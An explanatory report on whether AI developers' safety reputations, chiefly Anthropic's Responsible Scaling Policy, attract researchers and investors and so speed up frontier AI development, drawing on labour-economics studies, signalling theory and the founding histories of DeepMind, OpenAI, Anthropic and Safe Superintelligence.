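# Does a safety reputation draw researchers and money into frontier AI development?

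## What is the claim that a safety reputation speeds up AI development?

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) present themselves as more careful than their competitors. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, is the best known. Critics argue that its reputation for safety attracts researchers and investors who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, which speeds up the development of a technology the company describes as dangerous. Defenders answer that the same people and money would have gone to less careful companies, and that rivals have to become more careful to keep their staff.

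A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. These companies improve their models largely through scaling, which means training them with more computing power, data and research effort. In 2019 a team at OpenAI, several of whom later founded Anthropic, found that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. A developer that raises another billion dollars can therefore spend it on computing power with a fair idea of the improvement it will get. Because money plays such an unusually direct role in this research, the argument about safety reputations concerns investors as much as researchers.

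### Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects alongside stockholders' financial interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. On other stockholder votes, a company belonging to the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the voting power. Anthropic sets all this out at the front of the filing, where it tells investors that the structure fits its commitment to AI safety.

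Anthropic's best-known safety document is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023 and revised several times since. The RSP is a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules for which tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, describes the original policy in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined levels of capability at which a model would become more dangerous. For each level it specified safeguards, which it named AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was approaching the next level and the company could not put the matching safeguards in place.

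Anthropic tests a model, compares the results with a threshold, and moves to a higher level of protection if the results require it. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the 2024 version, in which ASL-2 covered the models of the time and ASL-3 was for models that could help someone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do research autonomously. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 in October 2024 included classifiers, which are AI models that check each prompt and answer as it appears, and later review of conversations for signs of misuse. They also required more than one person to approve access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

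Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and it now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only as labels for safeguards it already maintains.

### The argument

The claim that all this speeds up AI has four links:

1. A safety framework makes a developer look trustworthy.
2. That trust brings in researchers and investors.
3. Some of them would not otherwise have entered frontier development.
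4. With their work and money added, the frontier moves faster.

The conclusion needs every one of these, and they call for quite different kinds of evidence.

The framework itself may not be the source of the trust. Anthropic's reputation also rests on its safety research, its governance and its executives' public warnings. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that for five years talk of existential risk has set Anthropic apart from its competitors much as a product feature would. If that is right, the RSP may add little to the reputation Anthropic would have had without it. One way to test this would be to compare what researchers and investors thought of Anthropic before and after it published the policy, or before and after it loosened it. It would also help to know what they think of other developers with similar documents, because safety frameworks are no longer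 unusual. GovAI describes them as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Once every large developer is legally required to have a framework, having one cannot do much to distinguish any of them.

There is at least one clear example of the next step, from trust to recruitment. The State of AI, drawing on an interview in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher, joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation. This is a secondhand account of one person's decision. Better evidence would show, across many people, how often candidates with several offers choose Anthropic, whether they accept lower pay to work there, and in which direction staff move between companies. For investors, better evidence would be funding on terms that revenue and growth alone would not explain. In both cases, the effect of safety is hard to isolate because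 Anthropic also has some of the strongest models in the world and very valuable shares. A researcher who joins may care about all of these things and may not know which one decided the matter.

Even if a safety reputation attracts researchers, its effect on the size of the frontier workforce depends on where they would have gone otherwise. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic does not add to the number of people at the frontier, but a doctoral student does if they would otherwise have become a professor or refused on principle to work for any AI company less careful than Anthropic. The displacement share is the fraction of recruits who would otherwise have gone to a less careful frontier developer. If a careful developer hires 100 researchers and the displacement share is 80%, at most 20 of them are new to the frontier. If the share is 30%, up to 70 are. The same calculation applies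 to investors' money.

These numbers are only an illustration. The real share is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a person would have done in a world without Anthropic, so the evidence has to be indirect. Some evidence about the alternatives people had comes from their previous jobs and competing offers, and from the later careers of those who turned Anthropic down or left it. For investors, one can check whether those who missed a funding round put the money into a rival instead.

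Extra researchers and money need not speed up progress in proportion, because computing chips may be scarce and some of the new staff do safety work, which makes models less dangerous, rather than capabilities work, which makes them more able. The distinction between the two is disputed. *What just happened?* argues that it has lost most of its meaning, because alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their designers intend, played a major part in advancing the frontier over the past decade. On that view, hiring for the safety team may also speed up frontier development. Measuring the effect would require estimates of how progress responds to additional researchers and computing power, and of how much rivals speed up when Anthropic releases something better.

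Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, as evidence that Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI has sped up development by a factor of nearly two. That figure is about automation and does not show how much of the speed comes from people and money that a safety reputation brought in, which could be most of it or hardly any.

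### Two replies

One reply to the third link is that the resources would have gone to less careful developers anyway. If this were entirely right, the displacement share would be close to 100%, and a careful developer would change who builds advanced AI but have little effect on when it is built. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, takes a slightly weaker position in a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He expects that if everyone with his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow, but only slightly.

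The other reply is that a careful developer puts pressure on its rivals by attracting staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the aim is to make AI companies compete on safety, which he calls a race to the top. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that rivals take more interest in a safety practice once candidates name it as their reason for turning those rivals down. This reply can hold even if Anthropic speeds up development. Amodei grants that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but holds that the company has still reduced the overall risk.

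The two replies are connected. Recruiting pressure works only if researchers choose employers partly for their safety practices, so anyone who relies on it has already accepted that trust brings people in. It also works best on people whom the rivals wanted and could have hired, since OpenAI has no reason to change over a researcher who would never have considered working there. A high displacement share would therefore help the defenders in two ways, because it would mean less added speed and more pressure on competitors, while a low share would mean the opposite.

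The critics include Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and several leaders of the PauseAI movement, all of whom signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter of 18 November 2026. The defenders include Dario Amodei and Karnofsky. Both have large financial stakes in Anthropic, Karnofsky through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei.

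The letter's claim is narrower than the argument above. Its signatories allege that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and that it races to build self-improving AI first. They do not claim that those investors and employees would otherwise have stayed out of frontier development, which is the step needed to link the branding to the speed of the whole field. The signatories also have different aims, so the long list of signatures does not show how many people think the branding speeds up AI. Guillaume Verdon, for example, helped to found effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of faster AI progress, so he presumably objects to Anthropic for another reason.

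### Framework, reputation and conduct

People who argue about this often confuse a company's written safety framework with its reputation for care and with the care it actually takes. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is public. Anthropic's reputation is what researchers, investors and the public believe about the company, whatever their reasons. Its conduct is what happens inside the company, such as whether staff run the tests properly and whether a worrying result delays a release.

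A company may not fully follow its own safety policy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late. It had also left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step, out of some tests. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The missing techniques look more serious than the missed deadline, because a weak test can make a model seem less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

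A company can also do more than its policy requires. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause development even where its policy does not call for a pause. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Such a pause is better evidence of care than a policy document because it is an action rather than a promise. How much better depends on what work continues during the pause, since a company can withhold a model from the public and still train its successor.

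Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of recklessly rushing to build self-improving systems, as The Straits Times reported in *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). According to The State of AI, he called Anthropic's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors keep moving.

Evidence about whether Anthropic deserves its safety reputation is regularly used as if it settled whether that reputation draws people and money into frontier AI development. The Future of Life Institute lists ways in which Anthropic's behaviour departs from its image, including its retreat from the promise to pause. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, contrasts the company's "safety" branding with its attempt to build self-improving AI. Even if every criticism is right and the reputation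 is undeserved, it may or may not have brought anyone new into the field. If researchers and investors came to believe the criticism, the attraction would weaken, and so would any acceleration it causes. Proof that Anthropic is as careful as it claims would not refute the claim that its reputation speeds up AI development either, because a deserved reputation can draw people in just as well as an undeserved one, and perhaps better, since fewer of them would leave.

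The two replies depend more on a lab's conduct. When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, the world is safer only if Anthropic handles its models better, and a better-written policy does not establish that. Likewise, pressure on rivals makes the world safer only if they handle their models better, and they may find it easier to copy Anthropic's policy than its practices.

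## Why would a safety framework attract researchers and investors?

Some people will take less money for a job with interesting problems or an employer they admire, and most want extra for work that is dull or dangerous. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. If AI researchers value a developer's caution, a careful developer can hire them for lower pay.

Suppose one developer offers a researcher $1.0 million a year and a more careful one offers her $0.8 million. She takes the lower offer if the careful developer's conduct is worth more than $200,000 a year to her. If the careful developer hires 500 researchers on those terms, it saves $100 million a year, which it can spend on computing power. Its reputation therefore adds to its budget even if all 500 would otherwise have worked for the rival.

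The same reasoning can also bring new people into frontier development. A professor who earns $250,000 and thinks advanced AI is dangerous might want at least $1.5 million to work for the less careful developer, because he believes he would be doing harm there, but only $0.7 million to work for the careful one. He would then accept $0.8 million from the careful developer but turn down $1.0 million from its rival. The displacement share falls as more recruits resemble this professor.

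The pay discount a company can get depends on the least enthusiastic person it needs to hire. A developer with 500 staff, all of whom value its conduct at $200,000 or more, can pay each of them $0.8 million. If it grows to 2,000 staff, and the least enthusiastic values its conduct at only $20,000, it has to offer $0.98 million. Unless it can pay people differently for the same work, it has to pay the original 500 that much too. A fast-growing developer may therefore pay close to the market rate even though its reputation attracts many of its staff. The reputation then brings it more or better applicants for the same pay.

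### Evidence that workers accept less

These trades are hard to see in ordinary pay data because the most able people tend to get both higher pay and more of what they like about their work. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by studying postdoctoral biologists who had each received several job offers. He found that a given biologist's offers paid less when the job involved more science. The result held among offers from employers other than universities, so low academic salaries alone do not explain it. It did depend on comparing offers to the same person, as one would expect if differences in ability hide the trade.

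Stern's biologists are the most like AI researchers of all the workers in these studies. However, part of their pay cut could be an investment in their careers, because staying active in science builds a scientific reputation that may raise their pay later. Researchers don't get that benefit just from working for a cautious employer.

Field experiments test the question more directly, because researchers can tell some workers about an employer's good works and leave others uninformed. *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports two. In 2011, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small sums, and asked 434 workers for the lowest payment they would accept for a minute of interpreting images. Workers who had read about the company's charitable giving wanted 14.0 cents on average, compared with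 15.8 cents for the others. The gap of about 12% was only marginally significant, so it could be chance.

The result was much clearer for the best workers. Without the message, people with a perfect record on the site wanted about 7 cents more than others. The message reduced that gap by about 6 cents.

Burbano's second experiment, in 2013, used a real start-up hiring freelancers for data entry on the website Elance. Some of the 79 bidders saw a short message in which the company said it wanted to benefit the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 that the others bid. A few very high bids account for part of the difference, which fell to around $30 when Burbano left out extreme bids and adjusted for workers' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent service to consumers, and she could not separate the effect of that phrase from the rest.

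People may accept lower pay from a company that gives to charity because they take the giving as a sign that it will treat them fairly. Burbano found more support for this explanation than for the idea that they enjoy working for a good cause. On Mechanical Turk, workers who saw the giving programme as a sign of fair treatment asked for about 4 cents less than others who had read the same message. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a good reputation can attract people who have no interest in the cause. A researcher who hardly thinks about the risks of AI might still prefer a careful developer because she expects it to keep its promises to her.

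Critics of Anthropic have in mind something closer to job applications than to wage demands. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a real data-entry firm and advertised on Craigslist in 12 American cities. They then sent more than 1,100 interested people further details, varying the wage at random between $11 and $15 an hour. Some people also received four sentences truthfully explaining that the firm worked for charitable clients and charged them only its costs. The higher wage, a 36% increase, raised the number of applications by about 32%, and the four sentences raised it by about 24%.

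The people it attracted were also better at the job. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that they produced each unit of work for roughly 25% less than recruits who had received the neutral letter. They also found that good works and higher pay reinforced each other, so a careful AI developer does not have to choose between them. However, the extra applicants may have passed over other firms' advertisements, in which case the total number of data-entry workers did not grow.

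A company's good works can also make its staff behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, employed more than 3,000 people and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the firm brought social responsibility into the job. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves a lapse elsewhere. Applying this directly to AI laboratories would be a stretch, but it is a reason not to assume that people who join a careful company will be careful themselves.

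### A model of workers with a mission

Besley and Ghatak (2005) model these ideas in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. An employer needs a worker to carry out a project. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that the project succeeds, and this effort lowers her payoff by e²/2. Because the employer cannot observe effort, it pays a basic wage w whatever happens and a bonus b if the project succeeds. A worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth θ if the project succeeds.

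Her best choice of effort is e = b + θ, so satisfaction motivates her exactly as much as a bonus of the same size. If she could get a payoff of u elsewhere, and u is high enough to matter, the employer has to offer her

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ.

A worker who cares only about money has θ = 0 and gives the employer no discount. If the job market requires a bonus of 0.6 for that worker, someone with θ = 0.2 will accept 0.4 and work just as hard. Suppose rivals then become more generous, so that the first worker needs 0.8 and the motivated one needs 0.6. The employer with a mission has to match the whole increase but keeps its discount of 0.2, which shrinks from a third of the market bonus to a quarter. In a bidding war for AI researchers, a safety discount would therefore become harder to detect, even if researchers cared about safety as much as before.

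In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers end up with employers who share their mission, because matched pairs produce more than mismatched ones and can share the gain. But the model assumes a fixed number of workers who choose only which employer to join, so it does not determine the displacement share.

An employer can also adjust its mission to suit its staff. Besley and Ghatak give an example in which missions lie along a line, and the employer and the worker each have an ideal point on it. When the employer can commit to a mission in advance, its best choice is halfway between the two points, because the worker's extra effort and the saving on bonuses outweigh what the employer gives up. A safety framework may be such a compromise between executives who want to grow quickly and researchers who would rather go slowly.

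However, staff will work for less only if they expect the mission to last. Candidates who realize that an employer could change its mission after hiring them will want more money or stay away. Besley and Ghatak call this danger "mission drift" and suggest a board of trustees as one protection against it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could serve this purpose.

### Which promises are costly to copy?

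The model assumes that workers can see what kind of employer they are dealing with, but someone choosing between AI developers cannot tell which ones are careful, since they all have a reason to say they are. Under Michael Spence's theory of signalling, a developer's claim is believable when it is backed by a costly signal, which is an action that a company without the claimed quality would find too expensive to copy.

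Suppose a reputation for care is worth $100 million a year to any developer that has it. Writing a safety policy costs about $1 million, so careful and careless companies will both write one, and job candidates can't use it to tell them apart. Now suppose a developer commits to finishing a demanding set of tests before each release. The extra delay costs a careful company $60 million, because it would have run most of the tests anyway, and a careless company that had planned to skip them $150 million. Only the careful company gains by making the commitment, so candidates can take it as evidence that the developer is careful.

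By this standard, many parts of a safety framework are easy to fake. Any company can publish definitions of dangerous capabilities, describe its tests or promise to pause in circumstances that may never arise. The promise restricts the company only if those circumstances arise, and a company that can rewrite its own policy may avoid the restriction even then, as Anthropic did when it loosened its pledge to pause. Safeguards in daily use are harder to fake. For example, classifiers that check every prompt use computing power and sometimes turn away legitimate customers.

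Delaying a product is one of the clearer costly signals. Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats that delay as a costly signal because the company could not recover what it lost by waiting. Outsiders may still misread a delay, because a developer that is short of chips or whose model is not ready also releases late and can say it did so for safety. CSET warns that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences.

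Using outside evaluators is good evidence that a developer is careful if the evaluators can publish bad results and the developer cannot choose friendlier ones, because a careless company would have something to lose. It is much weaker evidence if the developer chooses the evaluators and they need its permission to publish, because a careless company could then use them at little risk. Secrecy does not prove that a company is hiding a problem, however. CSET notes that openness can conflict with privacy and security. A careful developer also has good reasons to protect its models from theft.

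Binding governance requires founders and investors to give up some control. It is stronger evidence of a commitment to safety for job candidates when that control is hard to take back. A trust that founders and investors can abolish when it becomes inconvenient is not much better evidence than a policy they can rewrite.

People do not follow the theory closely. In Burbano's Elance experiment, bidders asked for less money after reading a bare statement of good intentions, which any company could have copied for free. They had little reason to investigate an employer they would work for only briefly. A researcher choosing where to spend several years has more reason to investigate, and may have friends inside the company who can tell her how it responds when a safety test goes badly.

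Giving to charity can also fail to make an employer more attractive to workers. *Corporate Social Responsibility as a Signal in the Labor Market* (Dadon, Villeval and Zultan, 2024) describes a laboratory game in which employers could give to charity before offering a wage. In one version, workers had a 25% chance of losing their earnings in each round, and the employer could pay a small sum to cover the loss. The theory was that generous employers would help their workers, and that workers would expect this and accept their offers more readily. Neither happened in the full sample. Men did behave roughly as predicted, but Dadon and colleagues found this only in a later, exploratory analysis. If giving to charity does not predict how an employer treats its own workers, a developer's donations or safety publications may be a poor guide to whether it would delay a valuable product.

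Dadon and colleagues describe an experiment by Cassar and Meier in which workers became less productive when they thought their employer was doing good only to motivate them. A safety framework might therefore stop attracting researchers if they see it as a recruiting tool.

### Three reasons for investors to care

Investors might prefer a careful developer because they approve of it, because they think it is less likely to face legal trouble or public controversy, or because they think its products will sell. Any of these motives could raise its share price, but each would draw different investors and affect the speed of AI development differently.

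Investors who approve of a company will accept a lower return from it. Suppose everyone expects a developer to be worth $130 billion in a year. An investor who wants a 30% return will value it at $100 billion today, while one who accepts 25% because she thinks the company does good will value it at $104 billion. Such investors are likely to include charitable foundations, funds with ethical rules and wealthy individuals who worry about AI. They would refuse to invest in a careless rival even at a discount, and some would otherwise have stayed out of AI altogether, so this motive is the most likely to bring new money into frontier development. However, their effect on the price may be small, because a few ethical investors will pay the same price as everyone else if ordinary investors already want more shares than the company is selling.

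An investor worried about lawsuits and scandals gives up nothing by choosing a careful developer. If a careless developer has a 10% chance of a disaster that costs it $50 billion, and a careful one has a 4% chance, their expected losses are $5 billion and $2 billion. The careful developer is then worth $3 billion more to any investor, whatever their views on ethics. Lenders should care most about this risk, because they lose money if the developer fails but gain nothing extra if it does very well. Most of these investors would also fund the careless developer at a low enough price, though a cautious pension fund might consider only the careful one.

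The wish to avoid legal trouble motivates investors to prevent only the harm that a company would have to pay for. Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so an accident that did a trillion dollars of damage would cost the owners of a $200 billion company at most $200 billion. These investors will therefore support precautions against leaks and lawsuits more readily than precautions against the worst disasters.

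Investors who don't care about safety themselves may still back a careful developer if they think customers care and will buy its products. This belief has some support, since Burbano cites research in which people paid more for products linked to charity. But Hedblom and colleagues find that researchers don't agree on whether social responsibility raises profits for companies in general. Investors with this motive would include anyone who buys shares in growing companies. They would pay a price in line with expected sales and want the developer to be only as careful as its customers notice. Without the careful developer, they would probably have invested in another AI company.

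A safety reputation can also attract investors by reducing what a developer spends on staff pay. If it saves the developer $100 million a year, the company is worth more to all its shareholders, including those who have never read the safety framework.

Investors and staff may later want different things. Besley and Ghatak expect donors to choose an organisation by its mission, much as workers do. But some donors may offer money on condition that the mission changes, which leaves staff less motivated and less productive. Besley and Ghatak were writing about nonprofits, but the same conflict could arise at an AI developer if researchers joined because it was cautious and shareholders invested for its sales.

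### From data-entry workers to AI researchers

A 14-cent task is very different from a job paying $1 million a year, and Burbano warns that her results do not apply directly to long-term staff who work inside a company. Dadon and colleagues cite a study of ordinary jobs by Nyborg and Zhang, based on Norwegian register data, as showing that responsible firms can pay lower wages. But none of these studies covers people who earn as much as frontier AI researchers, so the 12% and 44% reductions should not be used to predict their pay.

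There are reasons to expect a stronger effect among AI researchers. Someone earning $1 million a year can give up $200,000 without much change to how she lives, while few data-entry workers could give up a fifth of their income as easily. Her friends and colleagues also know who employs her, whereas the workers Burbano studied were anonymous. Burbano suggests that the effect could be larger in ordinary jobs, where an employer affects a worker's public image. Safety is also more closely tied to a researcher's own work. The experiments mostly concerned an employer's donations or choice of clients, while a researcher who thinks AI could kill people is deciding what she will help to build.

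That closeness could also weaken the effect. People with the strongest fears about AI may refuse to work for any frontier developer, however careful it is. People without those fears may feel that a safety framework slows their research, and want extra pay to put up with it.

Pay in shares makes it hard to measure how much a researcher gives up for safety. Suppose the careful developer's $0.8 million offer consists of $0.4 million in salary and $0.4 million in shares at today's price, while the rival offers $1.0 million in cash. If the researcher expects the shares to triple before she can sell them, the careful developer's offer is worth $1.6 million to her. She appears to be giving up $200,000 for safety, but she expects to come out $600,000 ahead.

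Shares may also change what a researcher wants after she joins, since her wealth then depends on the company's growth. Besley and Ghatak assume that pay doesn't change a worker's sense of mission, but acknowledge research suggesting that it can. If so, a developer that recruits people for their concern about safety could weaken that concern by making them rich.

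## Did earlier AI developers grow by promising safety?

DeepMind, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence all began with some promise about safety or the public good, though none started with a written safety framework like Anthropic's. Their histories therefore test a broader version of the first two links: whether such a promise makes a developer look trustworthy, and whether that trust attracts people and money.

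### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general-purpose AI. A year later Legg told an interviewer that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of engineered diseases. Their interest in AI risk helped them find money. Hassabis and Legg met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference organised by the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thiel invested, as did Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about AI risk and became an adviser to the company. Horizons Ventures, an ordinary venture capital firm, also invested, so a concern for safety was not a condition of investing.

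Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Afflictor's *An Ethics Board Will Have The Authority To Determine How Google Is...* quotes an Ars Technica report that the company had only 50 to 75 staff, 30 of them with doctorates in deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's models. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board to govern how it used the technology.

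In this case the buyer made the safety promise. DeepMind's founders wanted the board, and agreeing to it may have helped Google win a team that Facebook had also tried to buy. Google was paying mainly for people, so this was a form of recruitment. But Google gave up little by making the promise. It never disclosed who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it ever stopped anything. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, into what Google DeepMind describes as a single team led by Hassabis. The combined laboratory now builds Google's commercial models.

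### OpenAI's appeal to researchers

The evidence on OpenAI is much better, because Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects many of them. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a non-profit project that would recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers.

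Safety was part of the plan for OpenAI. Altman called it a "first-class requirement" in June. In November he proposed bylaws that would require board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and he wanted researchers' employment contracts to mention the rule.

While editing the opening paragraphs of the public announcement that December, Musk told Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In their drafts, they admitted that OpenAI's pay was low and hoped that the best researchers would care most about its goal and structure. They promised that OpenAI would benefit humanity without any duty to make money, and Musk's version added that it would spread AI's power widely. They did not promise to go slowly or to hold back dangerous models. Exhibits from the 2026 trial indicate that Musk also largely wrote OpenAI's mission.

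The pledge of money was also partly for show. Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to announce $100 million. Musk wanted a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. The pledge made the new laboratory look like a secure place to work, but the full $1 billion never arrived. OpenAI later put the non-profit's actual donations at less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

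#### What researchers gave up

In February 2016 Brockman sent Musk a list of what several researchers could earn elsewhere. The list can be used to compare different offers to the same person, as Stern did with biologists.

| Researcher | Pay elsewhere | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 at DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 salary plus Y Combinator shares |
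| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million at Facebook, offered verbally | $275,000 salary plus Y Combinator shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares at Google | $275,000 salary plus Y Combinator shares |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in shares | $175,000 salary plus a $125,000 bonus, payable in cash or shares |

Schulman gave up little or nothing. Zaremba accepted a salary less than a quarter of the figure Facebook had mentioned, along with shares that he could not sell for years. Goodfellow told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, and he joined. Tulloch was close to accepting but worried about the large pay cut, and he stayed at Facebook. Four people are too few to estimate an average pay cut. Their choices suggest that some researchers would give up hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to join OpenAI, for whatever reason, and that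 even a willing candidate would accept only so large a cut.

The discount came under pressure on the day of the launch, when Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. An hour later he reported that the staff felt great and were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. Altman had a reason to reassure his main donor, but he didn't rely on the mission alone. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each of them to promise to ignore counteroffers. By February Musk was telling Brockman to pay whatever it took. OpenAI raised its pay but kept a discount, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts for a bidding war. But its most famous scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had left Google to become a co-founder, reportedly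 earned more than $1.9 million in 2016.

#### Openness as a recruiting tool

OpenAI attracted researchers partly by giving them the freedom to publish. In January 2016 someone whose name is redacted in the court papers warned Musk that giving away powerful AI might increase the danger to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such systems. He wrote that, for the moment, sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

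This exchange makes OpenAI weaker evidence that promising safety attracts researchers. Like Stern's biologists, a researcher could have accepted less pay for the sake of the science, without thinking about AI risk. Sutskever also thought that recruitment was benefiting from a feature that a critic had just called unsafe. However, the founders did not entirely conceal their plans. In March 2016, Brockman prepared an answer for a *Wired* fact-checker saying that OpenAI might later hold back potentially dangerous technology.

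#### From people to computing power

At first OpenAI needed researchers more than computing power. Sutskever told Musk in February 2016 that progress depended on ideas from top people, and that large computing clusters helped but mattered less. By July 2017 he gave computing more weight. OpenAI had 55 staff and about 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, and he wanted 5,000 processors as soon as possible and 200 staff by January 2020. The mission that had brought in researchers had become a reason to expand, since producing the best AI results each year came first on his list of what OpenAI had to do "to be in the business of building safe AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

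OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for computing. Donors were not going to provide that much. Brockman wrote in a message that July that Musk thought the non-profit had been right at the start but might no longer be, and that he and Sutskever agreed. The founders then fell out over who would control a for-profit company. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk told Brockman and Sutskever either to leave or to carry on with OpenAI as a non-profit. Musk left the board in 2018. OpenAI created a for-profit arm the following year, and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

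Musk came to see this as a betrayal. In a message published by Tech Emails, which publishes documents from court cases, he told Altman that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was a "bait and switch". His lawsuit called OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Musk had been open to a for-profit company in 2017 and now owns a competitor, so he is not a neutral judge, but OpenAI did change in the way he describes. By November 2026 it was worth $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Most of the money in the later rounds came after OpenAI had products to sell, and long after it had stopped being purely a charity. The mission probably helped most by drawing the early team, whose results then attracted investors who did not need to care about the mission.

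### The split that created Anthropic

At the end of 2020 and in 2021, a group of OpenAI's staff left to start Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, who had earlier led the company's AI safety team, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the vice-president of safety and policy. Chris Olah, who ran the interpretability group, which tried to work out what happens inside a model, also left, as did Jack Clark, the policy director, Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez.

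Others had been central to making OpenAI's models more capable. Tom Brown had led the engineering of GPT-3, the company's best model at the time. Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a physicist who worked for OpenAI as a consultant, had done much of the research on how models improve as they are scaled up. Tom Henighan, Benjamin Mann, Nicholas Joseph and Kamal Ndousse also moved to Anthropic.

Anthropic's split from OpenAI was only partly a walkout by safety staff. OpenAI's main alignment team had seven members at the time. In a later count, four were still at OpenAI and none were at Anthropic. The team's leader, Paul Christiano, left OpenAI but did not join Anthropic. The new company took senior people who cared about safety and also many of those who knew best how to build a large language model. The second group made it possible for Anthropic to start near the frontier.

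The founders' explanation fits this mixture. Dario Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that the group shared two beliefs: that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that alignment or safety was needed in addition to scaling. He has denied that they left because of the Microsoft deal, and has said that it is more productive to pursue your own vision with people you trust than to argue with someone else's. These are a chief executive's recollections, and they put his company in a good light. Still, a group that wanted only to slow AI down would be unlikely to start another company to build it.

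OpenAI then replaced some of the people it had lost. It hired Jan Leike to lead its alignment team, and Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, who also worried about advanced AI, to work on policy. Leike and Ngo had both worked at DeepMind, which had its own safety team, so the split added one more frontier developer to those already recruiting people with these concerns.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after voting to remove Altman as chief executive. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross, who had led AI projects at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI colleague. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. The company promised on its website to make AI more capable "as fast as possible" while always keeping its safety work ahead (SiliconANGLE, 2024). It also said that its business model would protect its work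 from short-term commercial pressure.

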